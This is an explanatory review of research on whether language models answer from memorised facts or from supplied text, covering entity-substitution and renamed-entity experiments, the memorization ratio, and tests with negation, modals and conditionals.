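# Testing whether language models use memorised facts or the text in front of them: experiments with renamed and fictional worlds

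## Two sources for one answer, and how renaming separates them

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large collection of it. When it answers a question, it can draw on two kinds of knowledge. Parametric knowledge, also called the model's memory, consists of the facts that training has stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Contextual knowledge consists of the facts stated in the prompt, the text that the model receives with the question. The user may have pasted in that text, or a search step may have fetched it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes RAG as a common remedy for incomplete or outdated stored knowledge, and adds that models often ignore the supplied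 text when it conflicts with their memory.

The prompt and the model's memory often agree, and then a correct answer does not show which one the model used. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) called the respective roles of the two sources "ambiguous and opaque" and studied them through knowledge conflicts, cases in which the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. *DisentQA* (2022) links this ambiguity to trust, because a user who cannot tell whether an answer came from the document or from memory does not know what to check it against.

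### One passage in four conditions

Experimenters get around the ambiguity by changing the text and checking whether the answer stays the same. A two-sentence passage about Marie Curie shows how.

| Condition | Text in the prompt | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | None | In which city did Marie Curie grow up? | Warsaw |
| Real text | Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw. In 1891 she moved to Paris to study physics. | In which city did Marie Curie grow up? | Warsaw |
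| Altered text | Marie Curie grew up in Lisbon. In 1891 she moved to Paris to study physics. | In which city did Marie Curie grow up? | Lisbon |
| Renamed text | Ilna Torvane grew up in Drovenna. In 1866 she moved to Ostrel to study physics. | In which city did Ilna Torvane grow up? | Drovenna |

In the closed-book condition, the model has only its memory. If it answers "Warsaw", either the fact is in the weights and this wording brings it out, or the model made a good guess from knowing that Curie was Polish. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the fact is missing from the weights, because a differently worded question might have brought it out.

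When the prompt contains the real text, a model that answers "Warsaw" may have found it in the first sentence or may have known it already. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) note in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* that memory may likewise have inflated near-perfect scores on passages that match what a model knows. The wrong answer, "Paris", is more informative here, because it shows that the model confused the two cities and that its memory did not correct the mistake.

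The altered text separates the two sources. "Lisbon" almost certainly came from the passage, since it contradicts everything the model's training data is likely to have said about Curie's childhood. "Paris" is a reading error. "Warsaw" could mean that the model failed to extract the answer from the first sentence and used memory instead, or that it processed the sentence correctly and still answered from memory. "Warsaw" counts as wrong only because the experimenter asked for the answer according to the passage; someone who wants the truth about Curie should prefer it. Longpre and colleagues summarise such results with a memorization ratio, which is the share of answers that match the original fact among those that match either the original or the substituted one.

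No training document mentions Ilna Torvane, so the answer "Drovenna" must come from the renamed text. The model may still not have understood it, because the passage names two cities and a random choice between them would be right half the time. "Ostrel", the other city, is a reading error. "Warsaw" would be a sign of leakage, meaning that some clue left in the text had let the model identify the real person behind the invented one. The renamed text also changes the date to remove one such clue.

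Asking the renamed questions closed-book, without the accompanying text, shows whether renaming has stopped models from answering from memory. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) did this with questions that require combining facts from several pages. Models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real-name versions and close to zero on the renamed ones, measured by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

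Altered text tests whether a model follows the text or its memory when the two disagree, while renamed text tests how well it reads when memory can't help. Imagine two models that read equally well, one trained to defer to whatever document the user supplies and the other trained to resist false claims. On the altered passage the first replies "Lisbon" and the second "Warsaw", so their scores differ widely, but on the renamed passage they score the same. Basmov and colleagues object to altered text as a reading test because its results mix language skill with the reaction to conflict, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. Someone who wants to know whether a RAG system will accept a correction, however, needs to measure that reaction.

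Renaming takes only factual knowledge out of play. Gu and colleagues distinguish this knowledge, which attaches to named entities, from domain-general knowledge, such as arithmetic or what a university is. A model still needs to know that people grow up in cities and can move somewhere to study, and it would be hard to write a passage that required no such background.

### The simplest model of the gap

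Models usually score higher on real text than on renamed text, but they could do so even if they read both equally well, as a little algebra shows.

Suppose that a model extracts the right answer from a passage with probability *r*. Suppose also that when reading fails, it recalls the answer from memory with probability *k*. Then:

- score on real text = *r* + (1 − *r*)*k*
- score on renamed text = *r*
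- gap = (1 − *r*)*k*

Suppose *r* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.6, values invented for illustration. Out of 100 questions on real text, the model answers 80 correctly by reading and 12 of the remaining 20 from memory, for a score of 0.92. On the renamed copies, it still answers 80 correctly by reading but none from memory, so it scores 0.80. The model reads equally well in both conditions, and the gap of 0.12 comes entirely from losing the answers that memory supplied.

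The formula also shows why the gap (Gu and colleagues call it the knowledge advantage gap) is a poor measure of how much a model remembers. The gap is 0.03 for a model with *r* = 0.95 and *k* = 0.6, and also for one with *r* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.15, which recalls a quarter as much. Better reading shrinks the gap because there are fewer errors that memory could correct. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) also warn in *MemoReason* that a small gap may only reflect poor scores in both conditions. Dividing the gap by the error rate on renamed text gives *k*, here 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6.

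Psychologists who study human memory arrived at the same algebra decades ago. *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure* (Yonelinas and Jacoby, 1996) describes a method that Jacoby introduced in 1991 to separate recollection (*R*), the deliberate use of memory, from familiarity (*F*), its automatic influence. Participants read one list of words and heard another. In one test they were to accept words from either list, so either recollection or familiarity could lead them to accept a word they had read. The probability of this was *R* + *F* − *RF*, which equals *R* + (1 − *R*)*F*. In the other test they were to accept only words they had heard and reject any they recollected reading. They therefore accepted a word they had read only if it felt familiar and they failed to recollect reading it, with probability *F* − *RF*. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives *R*.

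The same subtraction works for the Curie passage, with the real text as the "in concert" condition and the altered text as the opposing one. If the model always follows the text when it successfully reads it, the invented numbers imply that it should answer "Lisbon" to the altered passage in 80 cases out of 100, "Warsaw" in 12 and something else in 8. Subtracting 0.12 from the real-text score of 0.92 recovers *r* = 0.80. A rate of "Warsaw" answers well above 12 in 100 would suggest that the model sometimes reads the sentence but answers from memory anyway.

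The equations borrowed from Yonelinas and Jacoby assume that the two processes are independent. Yonelinas and Jacoby concede that this has been the most controversial assumption of the approach, and critics argued that violating it biases the estimates. There is good reason to doubt it for language models, because famous people appear often in training data, which makes facts about them easier to recall and may well make passages about them easier to process. If the assumption held, *k* would equal the model's closed-book score on the same questions, and an experimenter can check whether it does.

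A model that never recalls a stored answer could produce the same two scores if its reading probability were 0.92 for passages with familiar names and 0.80 for passages with strange names. The gap of 0.12 would then be a familiarity effect. If the reading probability can differ between real text (*r*₁) and renamed text (*r*₂), the gap becomes (*r*₁ − *r*₂) + (1 − *r*₁)*k*, and the two scores cannot determine all three unknowns. Tighidet and colleagues therefore treat a general benefit from familiar content and the copying of a stored answer as separate hypotheses. They test the second with a shortcut rate, the share of wrong answers on renamed items that reproduce the real-world answer.

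### From numbered markers to invented names

The practice of hiding names is older than today's chatbots. In 2015 Hermann and colleagues at DeepMind, the AI company, built a large test of machine reading from news stories by CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Both outlets printed bullet-point summaries with their articles. The researchers made each question by deleting one name from a bullet point, and the program had to find the missing name in the article. This produced over a million training examples without anyone having to write a question.

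The test also had a flaw, because a program that had learned enough about the world, or about which words tend to go together, might fill the blank without reading the article. So Hermann and colleagues replaced the names of people, places and organisations in each story with numbered markers, such as "entity 6" for a film franchise and "entity 14" for one of its characters. The program could then use only the article's information about entity 14.

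Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, found the reasoning convincing but the result somewhat artificial. The software that assigned the markers made mistakes, such as failing to link two phrases that referred to the same person. Some questions became very hard or impossible even for people once the names were removed. Chen and colleagues judged that most of the last 20% of questions could not be answered because of such errors and the markers themselves.

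They also found that a fairly simple classifier got 67.9% of the CNN questions right, more than the earlier neural networks. It relied most on how often an entity appeared and on whether the words next to it matched the words around the blank. This finding is more awkward for test designers than their other one, because the task excluded memory, as intended, but required rather little reading. In the model above, *r* is the probability of getting the answer from the text by any means, including shallow ones.

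Later designs mostly swap one name for another. An invented name, unlike a marker, can show whether it stands for a person, a company or a town. In *SynthWorlds*, for example, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The text still reads like an encyclopaedia article.

### Updated facts, private documents and familiar benchmarks

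Facts can change after a model is trained, as in *DisentQA*'s example of who is president of the United States. In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and within hours the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Two days later, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly, as CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) recounts. The researchers concluded that the system decided inconsistently when to search. It had first answered from memory when it should have used text from a search.

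An episode from November 2025 is closer to the altered-text condition. Before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025 and gave it news articles to prove it. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model insisted that he was trying to trick it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it accepted the date only once it had live access to the internet.

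That is one anecdote, and the broader evidence suggests that such stubbornness is no longer the usual failure. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. Once a chatbot had found the right source, it almost always extracted the right answer; over 70% of the errors came from failing to find that source. Scores on the full set ranged from 69% for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. In a separate comparison, chatbots scored 89 to 97% with search and 51 to 61% without it. Even the scores without search were well above the roughly 20% expected from guessing among five options, although the events were later than the models' training data. Chatbots can evidently use background knowledge and the plausibility of the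 options to answer correctly when neither memory nor the prompt contains the fact.

Deferring to the prompt also causes errors when the prompt is false. When Suzgun and colleagues added subtle false premises to the questions, accuracy dropped to between 19 and 70%, and the chatbot that accepted these premises most often did so 64% of the time.

With private documents, by contrast, the model usually has nothing to recall, so there is no conflict with the text. The people and events in a firm's contracts or a patient's file were never in its training data, so the renamed score is a better forecast of how well it will handle them. In the invented example, a buyer who tested the model on famous people would expect 92 right answers in 100 and get 80.

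Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, have the opposite problem. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) lists several well-known ones, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions, in which many questions can be answered with only a stored fact. Sometimes the test questions themselves are in the training data, and Augenstein notes that scores can then fall sharply when the wording changes slightly.

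A test built to require reading can stop requiring it. MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions that each combine facts from several documents, was designed to be unanswerable without those documents. Gu and colleagues point out that Meta's Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26 out of 100 on it without any documents, and that researchers still use it to measure progress in retrieval and reasoning.

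## Swapping the answer inside a passage: the 2021 entity-substitution study

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues at Apple and the University of California, Irvine, published a procedure that much of the research on altered text uses. Their software changes the answer inside a passage, so that one question-answering dataset yields thousands of knowledge conflicts. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) calls this method, entity substitution, the most popular way to test how systems handle conflicting knowledge.

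### From Germany to Taiwan

The software starts with a question, a passage and an answer that appears in the passage. One example asks whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage mentions the American declaration of war on Germany in April 1917. The software then takes four steps:

1. It checks that the answer is a named entity and labels its type. There are five types: person, date, number, organisation and location. Germany is a location.
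2. It draws a replacement from a bank of entities, in this case Taiwan.
3. It replaces every mention of Germany in the passage, so that a later sentence about what Germany went on to do is now about Taiwan, as a poster by Longpre and colleagues shows.
4. It records Taiwan as the new correct answer and leaves the question as it was.

The method works only for answers of the five types, so the researchers discarded all other questions.

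The study used four policies for choosing the replacement answer. The examples in the table come from a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven.

| Policy | Replacement | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | – | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |
| Same type | Another answer of the same type from the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Wrong type | An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | – |
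| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |

The last two columns show the researchers' own ratings of 80 to 100 passages per policy. They rated a passage fluent if the replacement fitted grammatically. To check correctness, they marked the answer to the question in each passage and compared it with the answer the software had recorded. Raters and software disagreed on 9% of the original passages and 18% of those with a same-type swap, so even a model as accurate as the raters would not score 100% on altered passages. The wrong-type swaps are meant to be nonsensical, to test how a model handles an implausible passage.

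### What the memorization ratio counts

For each altered passage, the model can give the original answer, the substitute answer or something else. If *p*ₒ is the share of original answers and *p*ₛ the share of substitute answers, then:

memorization ratio = *p*ₒ / (*p*ₒ + *p*ₛ)

*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) restates one of the 2021 results as 17% original answers and 47% substitute answers. The ratio of original answers to the two combined is 17 / (17 + 47), or about 27%.

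The ratio leaves out the remaining 36% of answers, which matched neither, so it can be misleading on its own. A model that gave the original answer to 5 passages in 100, the substitute answer to 10 and something else to 85 would have a ratio of 33%. That is higher than 27%, even though the model would give the original answer less than a third as often.

Longpre and colleagues counted only questions that the model had first answered correctly with the original passage, since an error on the altered copy means little if the model also failed on the original. But this filter doesn't show that the model had memorised the answer, because it may have found "Germany" in the text. A model that has never learned the original answer will hardly ever produce it from memory, so its ratio will be low however it handles real conflicts. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points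 out this problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, used a stricter filter and kept only questions that the model could answer closed-book.

### What the 2021 readers did

The study tested readers, which are models that answer a question from a passage found by a search program. Most were versions of Google's T5, which writes out its answer. The researchers fine-tuned them (trained them further), mainly on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages. In training, each question came with one retrieved passage, which might not contain the answer. In the tests, the readers got either a passage known to contain the answer or an altered copy of it.

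With same-type swaps, the reader rarely gave the substitute answer more than half of the time. How often it gave the original answer depended heavily on what it had seen in fine-tuning. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on the training questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions with new answers. The memorised answers in these experiments therefore came largely from the fine-tuning set, and much less from the general text T5 was pretrained on.

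The ratio on familiar questions rose with model size, from under 15% for the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion. Li, Rawat and colleagues found the same trend in Google's PaLM models, which had 8 billion to 540 billion parameters (*Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, 2022).

It is less clear whether size itself causes this. Zhou and colleagues compared four sizes of InstructGPT, an early family of instruction-following models from OpenAI. The ratio rose with size on the full set of questions, but fell on the questions that each model could answer closed-book. A larger model has memorised more answers, so its overall ratio can rise even if it is less likely to stick to any particular one. The second comparison isn't quite fair, because the smallest model could answer only 121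 of the questions closed-book and the largest could answer 2,773. The 121 are probably very famous facts, which may be the hardest to override. Li and colleagues tested every model on the same questions, which all the models could answer closed-book, and the larger ones still followed the altered passage less often. So having memorised more answers can't be the whole explanation.

More recently, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts that state a false fact and then ask about it. Larger models again gave more answers from memory, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and memorised answers (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). The correlation was around 0.8 for facts that the smaller models often didn't know, such as who wrote a book, but below 0.5 for capitals and official languages, which all but the smallest models mostly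 knew. This supports the idea that larger models answer from memory more often partly because they know more. The pattern also varied a lot between model families, and rewording the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, so no single ratio can describe a model in general.

**Retriever quality.** Longpre and colleagues also trained readers on worse search results, using a lower-ranked passage instead of the top one. The less often the training passages contained the answer, the higher the ratio was afterwards. This makes sense because training rewards the right answer even when the passage lacks it, which teaches the reader to answer from memory.

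Li and colleagues tested this explanation by reducing the number of passages in the fine-tuning data that didn't support the expected answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, with many such mismatches, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM followed 15% of altered passages. After fine-tuning on data with far fewer mismatches, it followed 52%, although its training included no altered passages.

For questions about people, Longpre and colleagues sorted possible substitutes into five groups by Wikipedia page views. The model gave the substitute as its answer more often when the substitute was more popular. With obscure substitutes, it more often gave the original answer, and also more often gave an answer that matched neither. The effect was clear only on questions close to the training data.

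Readers also gave the original answer more often when it was a date or number than when it was a name. They did so most often when a swap put a name where a number belonged, giving the original answer to familiar questions at least 83% of the time. A passage that names a person where it should give a year is obviously corrupt, so ignoring it is arguably the better response. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such readers may have some unintended protection against planted misinformation.

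### Answers that matched neither

To find out what the remaining answers were, Longpre and colleagues sorted 40 of them by hand for each kind of swap. With same-type swaps, the 40 broke down as follows:

| What the reader did | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented an answer | 47.5% | "the oiled bird" for the meaning of *El Pollo Loco* |
| Copied an unrelated part of the passage | 17.5% | the number of agricultural workers instead of farmers |
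| Gave a variant of the substitute | 12.5% | "Amsterdam" for New Amsterdam |
| Gave another correct answer | 12.5% | a second university that the person had attended |
| Gave a variant of the original | 7.5% | "the astros" for the Houston Astros |
| Other | 2.5% | "al-qurnah", a town in Iraq, for what lies east of the River Jordan |

The scoring accepted only exact matches, so some of these answers belong in the ratio. If the sample is typical of the 36% of answers that were unmatched in the worked example, about 2.7 answers in 100 were variants of the original and 4.5 were variants of the substitute. Adding them changes the ratio only from 27% to 28%. The invented answers matter more, because by the same estimate they made up about 17 answers in 100, as many as the original answers did. Using the ratio to judge how often a reader's answer had no basis in the passage would therefore miss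 about half of the cases.

Replacing an answer with an alias, such as "Saint Peter" with "Simon Peter", contradicts nothing but can still lead a model to give a different answer. The researchers accepted either name, yet at least 15% of answers matched neither. Strict scoring explains much of this, since 40% of a sampled set of these answers were variants of the original.

The researchers tested one reader, RoBERTa, that could only answer by marking a stretch of the passage. As expected, its memorization ratio was close to zero. But it missed the substitute on at least 15% of the questions it had answered correctly before the swap, and on 27% in NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories. In the sample of 40, 65% of these errors were unrelated stretches of the passage. So some of the errors caused by a swap do not come from recalling the original answer.

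### Training readers on altered passages

As a remedy, Longpre and colleagues copied the training passages that contained the answer, replaced the answer in each copy with another of the same type, and added the copies to the training set, which grew by a quarter. The reader model could then no longer do well by memorising one answer per question. The table gives the results before and after this change. Exact match is the percentage of right answers on the unaltered passages.

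| Test questions | Memorization ratio (%) | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 29.5 → 2.6 | 70.9 → 64.9 |
| New questions, familiar answers | 27.1 → 1.9 | 62.7 → 64.2 |
| New questions, new answers | 1.5 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 40.0 |
| NewsQA | 9.3 → 0.6 | 21.4 → 25.8 |

The reader's score fell 6 points on the training questions, where memory had been most useful. It rose 7.1 points on new questions with new answers and 4.4 on NewsQA, where memory of the training set was little help, so the reader had probably become better at using the passage. Some of the gain might come from the larger training set.

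*DisentQA* repeated the experiment with the 11-billion-parameter T5. Training on altered passages raised accuracy on altered test passages from 66.8% to 79.6%. Accuracy rose further, to 85.0%, when the training also included empty or random passages for which the right response was "unanswerable". Accuracy on original passages stayed between 78% and 81% throughout. Training on altered passages also improved abstention. A model trained on empty and random passages but not on altered ones correctly answered "unanswerable" for only 28% of random test passages, and adding altered passages to the training raised this to 99%.

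Li and colleagues found that a model trained only on altered passages may still take its answer from text that is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question. Asked how British art survived in Normandy, and given a passage about Norman art in Britain, several models replied with the stonework and metalwork the passage mentioned. They therefore added irrelevant passages to the training data, with the model's own closed-book answer as the target. The largest PaLM then followed altered passages 24 times as often as after ordinary fine-tuning, and did six times as well at not taking answers from irrelevant ones.

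Training on false passages hardly taught the models any false facts. The share of closed-book answers that matched a planted falsehood rose from 0.6% to 0.7% in the largest PaLM and from 6.1% to 7.2% in the smaller of two T5 models.

Training models is harder when questions require both memorised facts and the supplied text. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes models that had to apply a false premise where it was relevant and use memorised facts otherwise. Fine-tuning on such questions quickly made the models rely too much on the premise, and they did not learn when to ignore it.

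Researchers still use the 2021 method. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) followed much the same steps in *Faithfulness-QA*, releasing 99,094 altered passages for training RAG systems. They checked automatically that the new name was present and the old one gone, but not that the result was plausible. In one passage, the actor David Soul is born in "Amritsar, Illinois".

Changing the prompt can also lower the ratio, without further training. Zhou and colleagues cut it from 35.2% to 3.0% in GPT-3.5 by presenting the passage as something a man called Bob had said, asking for the answer in Bob's opinion, and adding instructions and worked examples with altered facts.

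### Readers trained on many passages

By 2021 the best readers drew on more than one passage. Chen and colleagues repeated the substitution test on Fusion-in-Decoder, which is built on the 770-million-parameter T5 and combines up to 100 retrieved passages. They replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it and again counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly before the substitution. Each reader in the table was tested with the number of passages it was trained on. "Answer found" is the percentage of questions for which at least one retrieved passage contained the answer.

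| Passages | Natural Questions: answer found (%) | Natural Questions: ratio (%) | TriviaQA: answer found (%) | TriviaQA: ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.5 | 14.1 | 67.1 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 81.7 | 16.9 |
| 20 | 83.1 | 2.0 | 85.7 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 86.8 | 2.1 | 87.2 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 88.7 | 3.6 | 87.9 | 8.5 |

With 100 passages, the ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The ratios may be low because the altered answer appears many times in the prompt, but another comparison suggests that training matters more. Chen and colleagues also tested the reader trained on 100 passages with just one passage. Its ratio was 1.5% on Natural Questions and 13.3% on TriviaQA, compared with 14.1% and 34.8% for the reader trained on one passage.

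Longpre and colleagues had concluded that common readers of this kind were unlikely to put retrieved text above their memory. This reliance on memory now looks like a result of training the readers on a single passage per question, which often lacked the answer. Their own experiment with worse search results had also suggested this, so the two studies disagree less than their headline numbers imply. Chen and colleagues didn't test their result on much larger models, and they expect it not to hold for models with far more stored knowledge.

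They also confirmed that the models had memorised answers from the fine-tuning data. With every passage altered, the ratio on Natural Questions was 4.1% when the original answer had appeared in that data and 0.5% when it hadn't.

Memory had more influence when the passages disagreed with each other. Chen and colleagues altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer, which left the original and the substitute with about equal support. On Natural Questions the reader gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. Odd substitutes don't seem to explain this, because the original kept a similar lead when the substitute was a valid answer to another interpretation of the question. A search that returns both outdated and current pages creates the same situation, and memory could make a reader more likely to give the outdated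 answer.

A low ratio doesn't show that a reader has understood its passages, either. In another test, Chen and colleagues left the answer in place but negated the verb. For a question about when the Buffalo Bills last won their division, they edited a passage to say that the 1995 team "did not win" it. The reader should then have stopped answering "1995". Yet even when they had negated every sentence that contained the answer, the reader with 100 passages still gave the original answer 71% of the time. The substitution test can't detect this failure, because a reader can give the substitute answer just by copying the most plausible date from the altered passage.

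## Invented entities against contradicted facts: a 2024 reading test

Chen and colleagues showed that a reader can pass the substitution test and still miss a "not". In 2024 Basmov and colleagues, at Bar-Ilan University and the Allen Institute for AI, studied this kind of failure more closely. They used one-sentence passages, so that neither length nor difficult content could explain a mistake, and compared real, altered and renamed versions.

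The test used two versions of GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), GPT-4, Meta's LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. All were released in 2023 and are now outdated.

### Fifty sentences in three versions

The researchers chose 50 simple questions from WebQuestions, a collection of factual questions, that ChatGPT answered correctly without a text to read. They used ChatGPT's own answer as the real text. To make the altered text, they replaced the correct answer with a false one. To make the renamed text, they kept the answer and replaced the subject in both the text and the question. They drafted the changes with ChatGPT's help and reviewed every item by hand.

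| Version | Text in the prompt | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? | women's rights |
| Altered | Mary Wollstonecraft fought for immigrants' rights. | What did Mary Wollstonecraft fight for? | immigrants' rights |
| Renamed | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | What did the Zogloxians fight for? | women's rights |

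The prompt told the model to answer with words from the text, or with "None" if the text didn't answer the question.

On real text, every model had a perfect or nearly perfect F1 score, and scores on renamed text were only slightly lower. On altered text, GPT-3.5 scored below 70% with both prompts tested, and GPT-4 did so with one of them. With the other prompt, GPT-4 did about as well as on real text, and so did LLaMA 2 and Mixtral.

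The better of GPT-4's two prompts included the instruction that the answer "should be an exact span extracted from the text". The other called for the shortest possible answer and mentioned the text only to explain when to reply "None". Rewording a prompt wouldn't improve a model's ability to read, so GPT-4 could presumably understand the altered sentences with either prompt.

### Why altered text is a poor reading test

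Basmov and colleagues object that scores on altered text depend on both reading skill and how a model reacts when the text contradicts facts it has memorised. GPT-3.5's results illustrate this. The model would look like a poor reader if tested only on altered text, yet it found nearly all the answers in renamed sentences with the same structure.

The researchers also checked the wrong answers by hand. On plain altered statements, 93% of the errors were abstentions, in which the model replied that the text contained no answer, and only 7% were answers from memory. For example, when a text stated that the Deutsche Mark is the currency of Germany now, the model replied "The Euro".

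The memorization ratio would reflect almost none of this. Suppose a model takes the answer from the text for 65 of 100 altered sentences, and its 35 errors split in the same proportions, into about 32.5 abstentions and 2.5 answers from memory. Its ratio is 2.5 / (65 + 2.5), or about 4%, which looks excellent even though the model failed on about a third of the questions.

Whether those abstentions should count as errors depends on what the test is for. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) also uses passages with swapped entities, but it examines whether small RAG models abstain and treats their failure to do so as the problem, so the same reply could be marked correct there.

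The near-perfect scores on renamed text don't prove much about reading either. "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights" contains only one possible answer to the question, and a program could find it by copying whatever follows the verb. The scores do show that poor reading didn't cause the models' errors on the altered sentences. Measuring how well the models read required harder sentences.

### When "None" is the right answer

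They made the sentences harder by changing the grammar while keeping the content. Each renamed sentence got five new versions, none of which states that the event happened. The conditional examples in this table are slightly shortened.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. |
| Expression of doubt | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. |
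| Modal verb | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. |
| Conditional, if-clause | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, they might have advanced equality. |
| Conditional, would-clause | If their society were progressive, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. |

The question was still "What did the Zogloxians fight for?", but the correct answer was now "None". The researchers left the question unchanged because changing it to "What might the Zogloxians fight for?" would have made it answerable from the text again.

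All the models except Mixtral handled simple negation fairly well, though not quite as well as plain statements. With "unlikely", GPT-3.5 remained accurate, but most of the others did noticeably worse, especially LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. Every model's accuracy fell sharply with conditionals and modal verbs, especially modal verbs. In 94.64% of its errors, ChatGPT answered as if the added words weren't there.

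Because the Zogloxians don't exist, memory of the facts can't explain these errors. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness when they asked 29 models whether one statement follows from others. All 29 made some basic mistakes with "if", "might" or "must". Some of the items used nonsense words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled". The models' answers to these items correlated at 0.85 with their answers to ordinary ones, so the errors had more to do with the logical words than with the subject matter.

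One possible cause is that models respond to individual words more than to how a sentence combines them. Li et al. (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, found that earlier models could override their world knowledge when a text described a hypothetical situation, though most seemed to do so by following simple word cues. A model that works this way would match "women's rights" in the Zogloxian sentence to a question that calls for something of that kind, and could easily miss "might".

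The modal items are open to objection, though, because a careful person who read that the Zogloxians "might have" fought for women's rights could reasonably answer "possibly women's rights" when asked what they fought for. The main scoring accepted only words from the text or "None", and the researchers asked again, up to 15 times, if a model replied in any other way. A version that allowed free replies showed the same trends, but a hedged answer still wouldn't have matched the expected "None". The conditionals are a fairer test, since "would have fought" implies that the Zogloxians did not.

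### Abstaining for the wrong reason

The researchers then made the same five changes to the real and altered sentences. The correct answer was always "None", so a model that relied only on the text should have scored the same on all three versions.

The scores differed most on modals and conditionals, where most models did worst on real text, better on renamed text and best on altered text. Basmov and colleagues argue that contradictions make models abstain, whether or not abstention is correct. This lowers scores on plain statements but raises them on hypothetical ones, where the models are "right for the wrong reasons". If so, GPT-4's better results on "might" in a false sentence about Wollstonecraft than in a sentence about the Zogloxians don't show that it understands the word better there.

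A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a model takes account of "might" with probability *m*, and then abstains. Otherwise it treats the sentence as a plain statement. If that statement contradicts its memory, it abstains with probability *a*, and if not, it copies the answer. Then:

- score on plain altered text = 1 − *a*
- score on renamed text with "might" = *m*
- score on altered text with "might" = *m* + (1 − *m*)*a*

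With the hypothetical values *m* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.35, the model scores 0.65 on plain altered text. On sentences with "might", it scores 0.40 when they are renamed and 0.61 when they are altered. It understands "might" equally badly in both cases, so the 0.21 difference comes entirely from how it reacts to the conflict between the text and its memorised facts.

With real text, by contrast, the model is more likely to give the stored answer when the words in the sentence match it, even if the rest of the sentence cancels the claim. Tighidet and colleagues saw a hint of the same tendency in the nine newer models they tested, which seemed more likely to answer unanswerable questions about real entities, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of real text may be the 2024 study's most troublesome result for anyone who uses a model to extract facts from documents, because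 the model is especially likely to present a report's speculation as something the report states when the speculation matches the stored answer.

LLaMA 2 did not follow the pattern. It scored no better on altered hypothetical sentences than on renamed ones, and sometimes worse. According to the error analysis, this was because LLaMA 2 answered from memory more often than the other models did when faced with a contradiction. Such answers made up 30% of its errors. The scores alone might have suggested that conflict affected LLaMA 2 less, rather than in a different way.

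Results also differed for negated sentences, on which models scored best when the text was renamed. Given a sentence stating that the Deutsche Mark is not the currency of Germany, a model may correctly conclude that the text doesn't name the currency but then answer "Euro" from memory. Answers from memory made up 22% of the errors across all altered sentences where the model should have abstained, and they were most common with negation.

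Basmov and colleagues suggest a two-step process that would explain these cases. The model first judges whether the text contains an answer. If it judges that there is none, it searches its memory. It abstains if it finds nothing there, as with the Zogloxians, and otherwise either abstains or gives the stored answer. If it judges that the text does contain an answer, it compares that answer with its memory, gives it if the two agree and tends to abstain if they don't. They present this as a working hypothesis, inferred from the models' replies without examining their internal workings.

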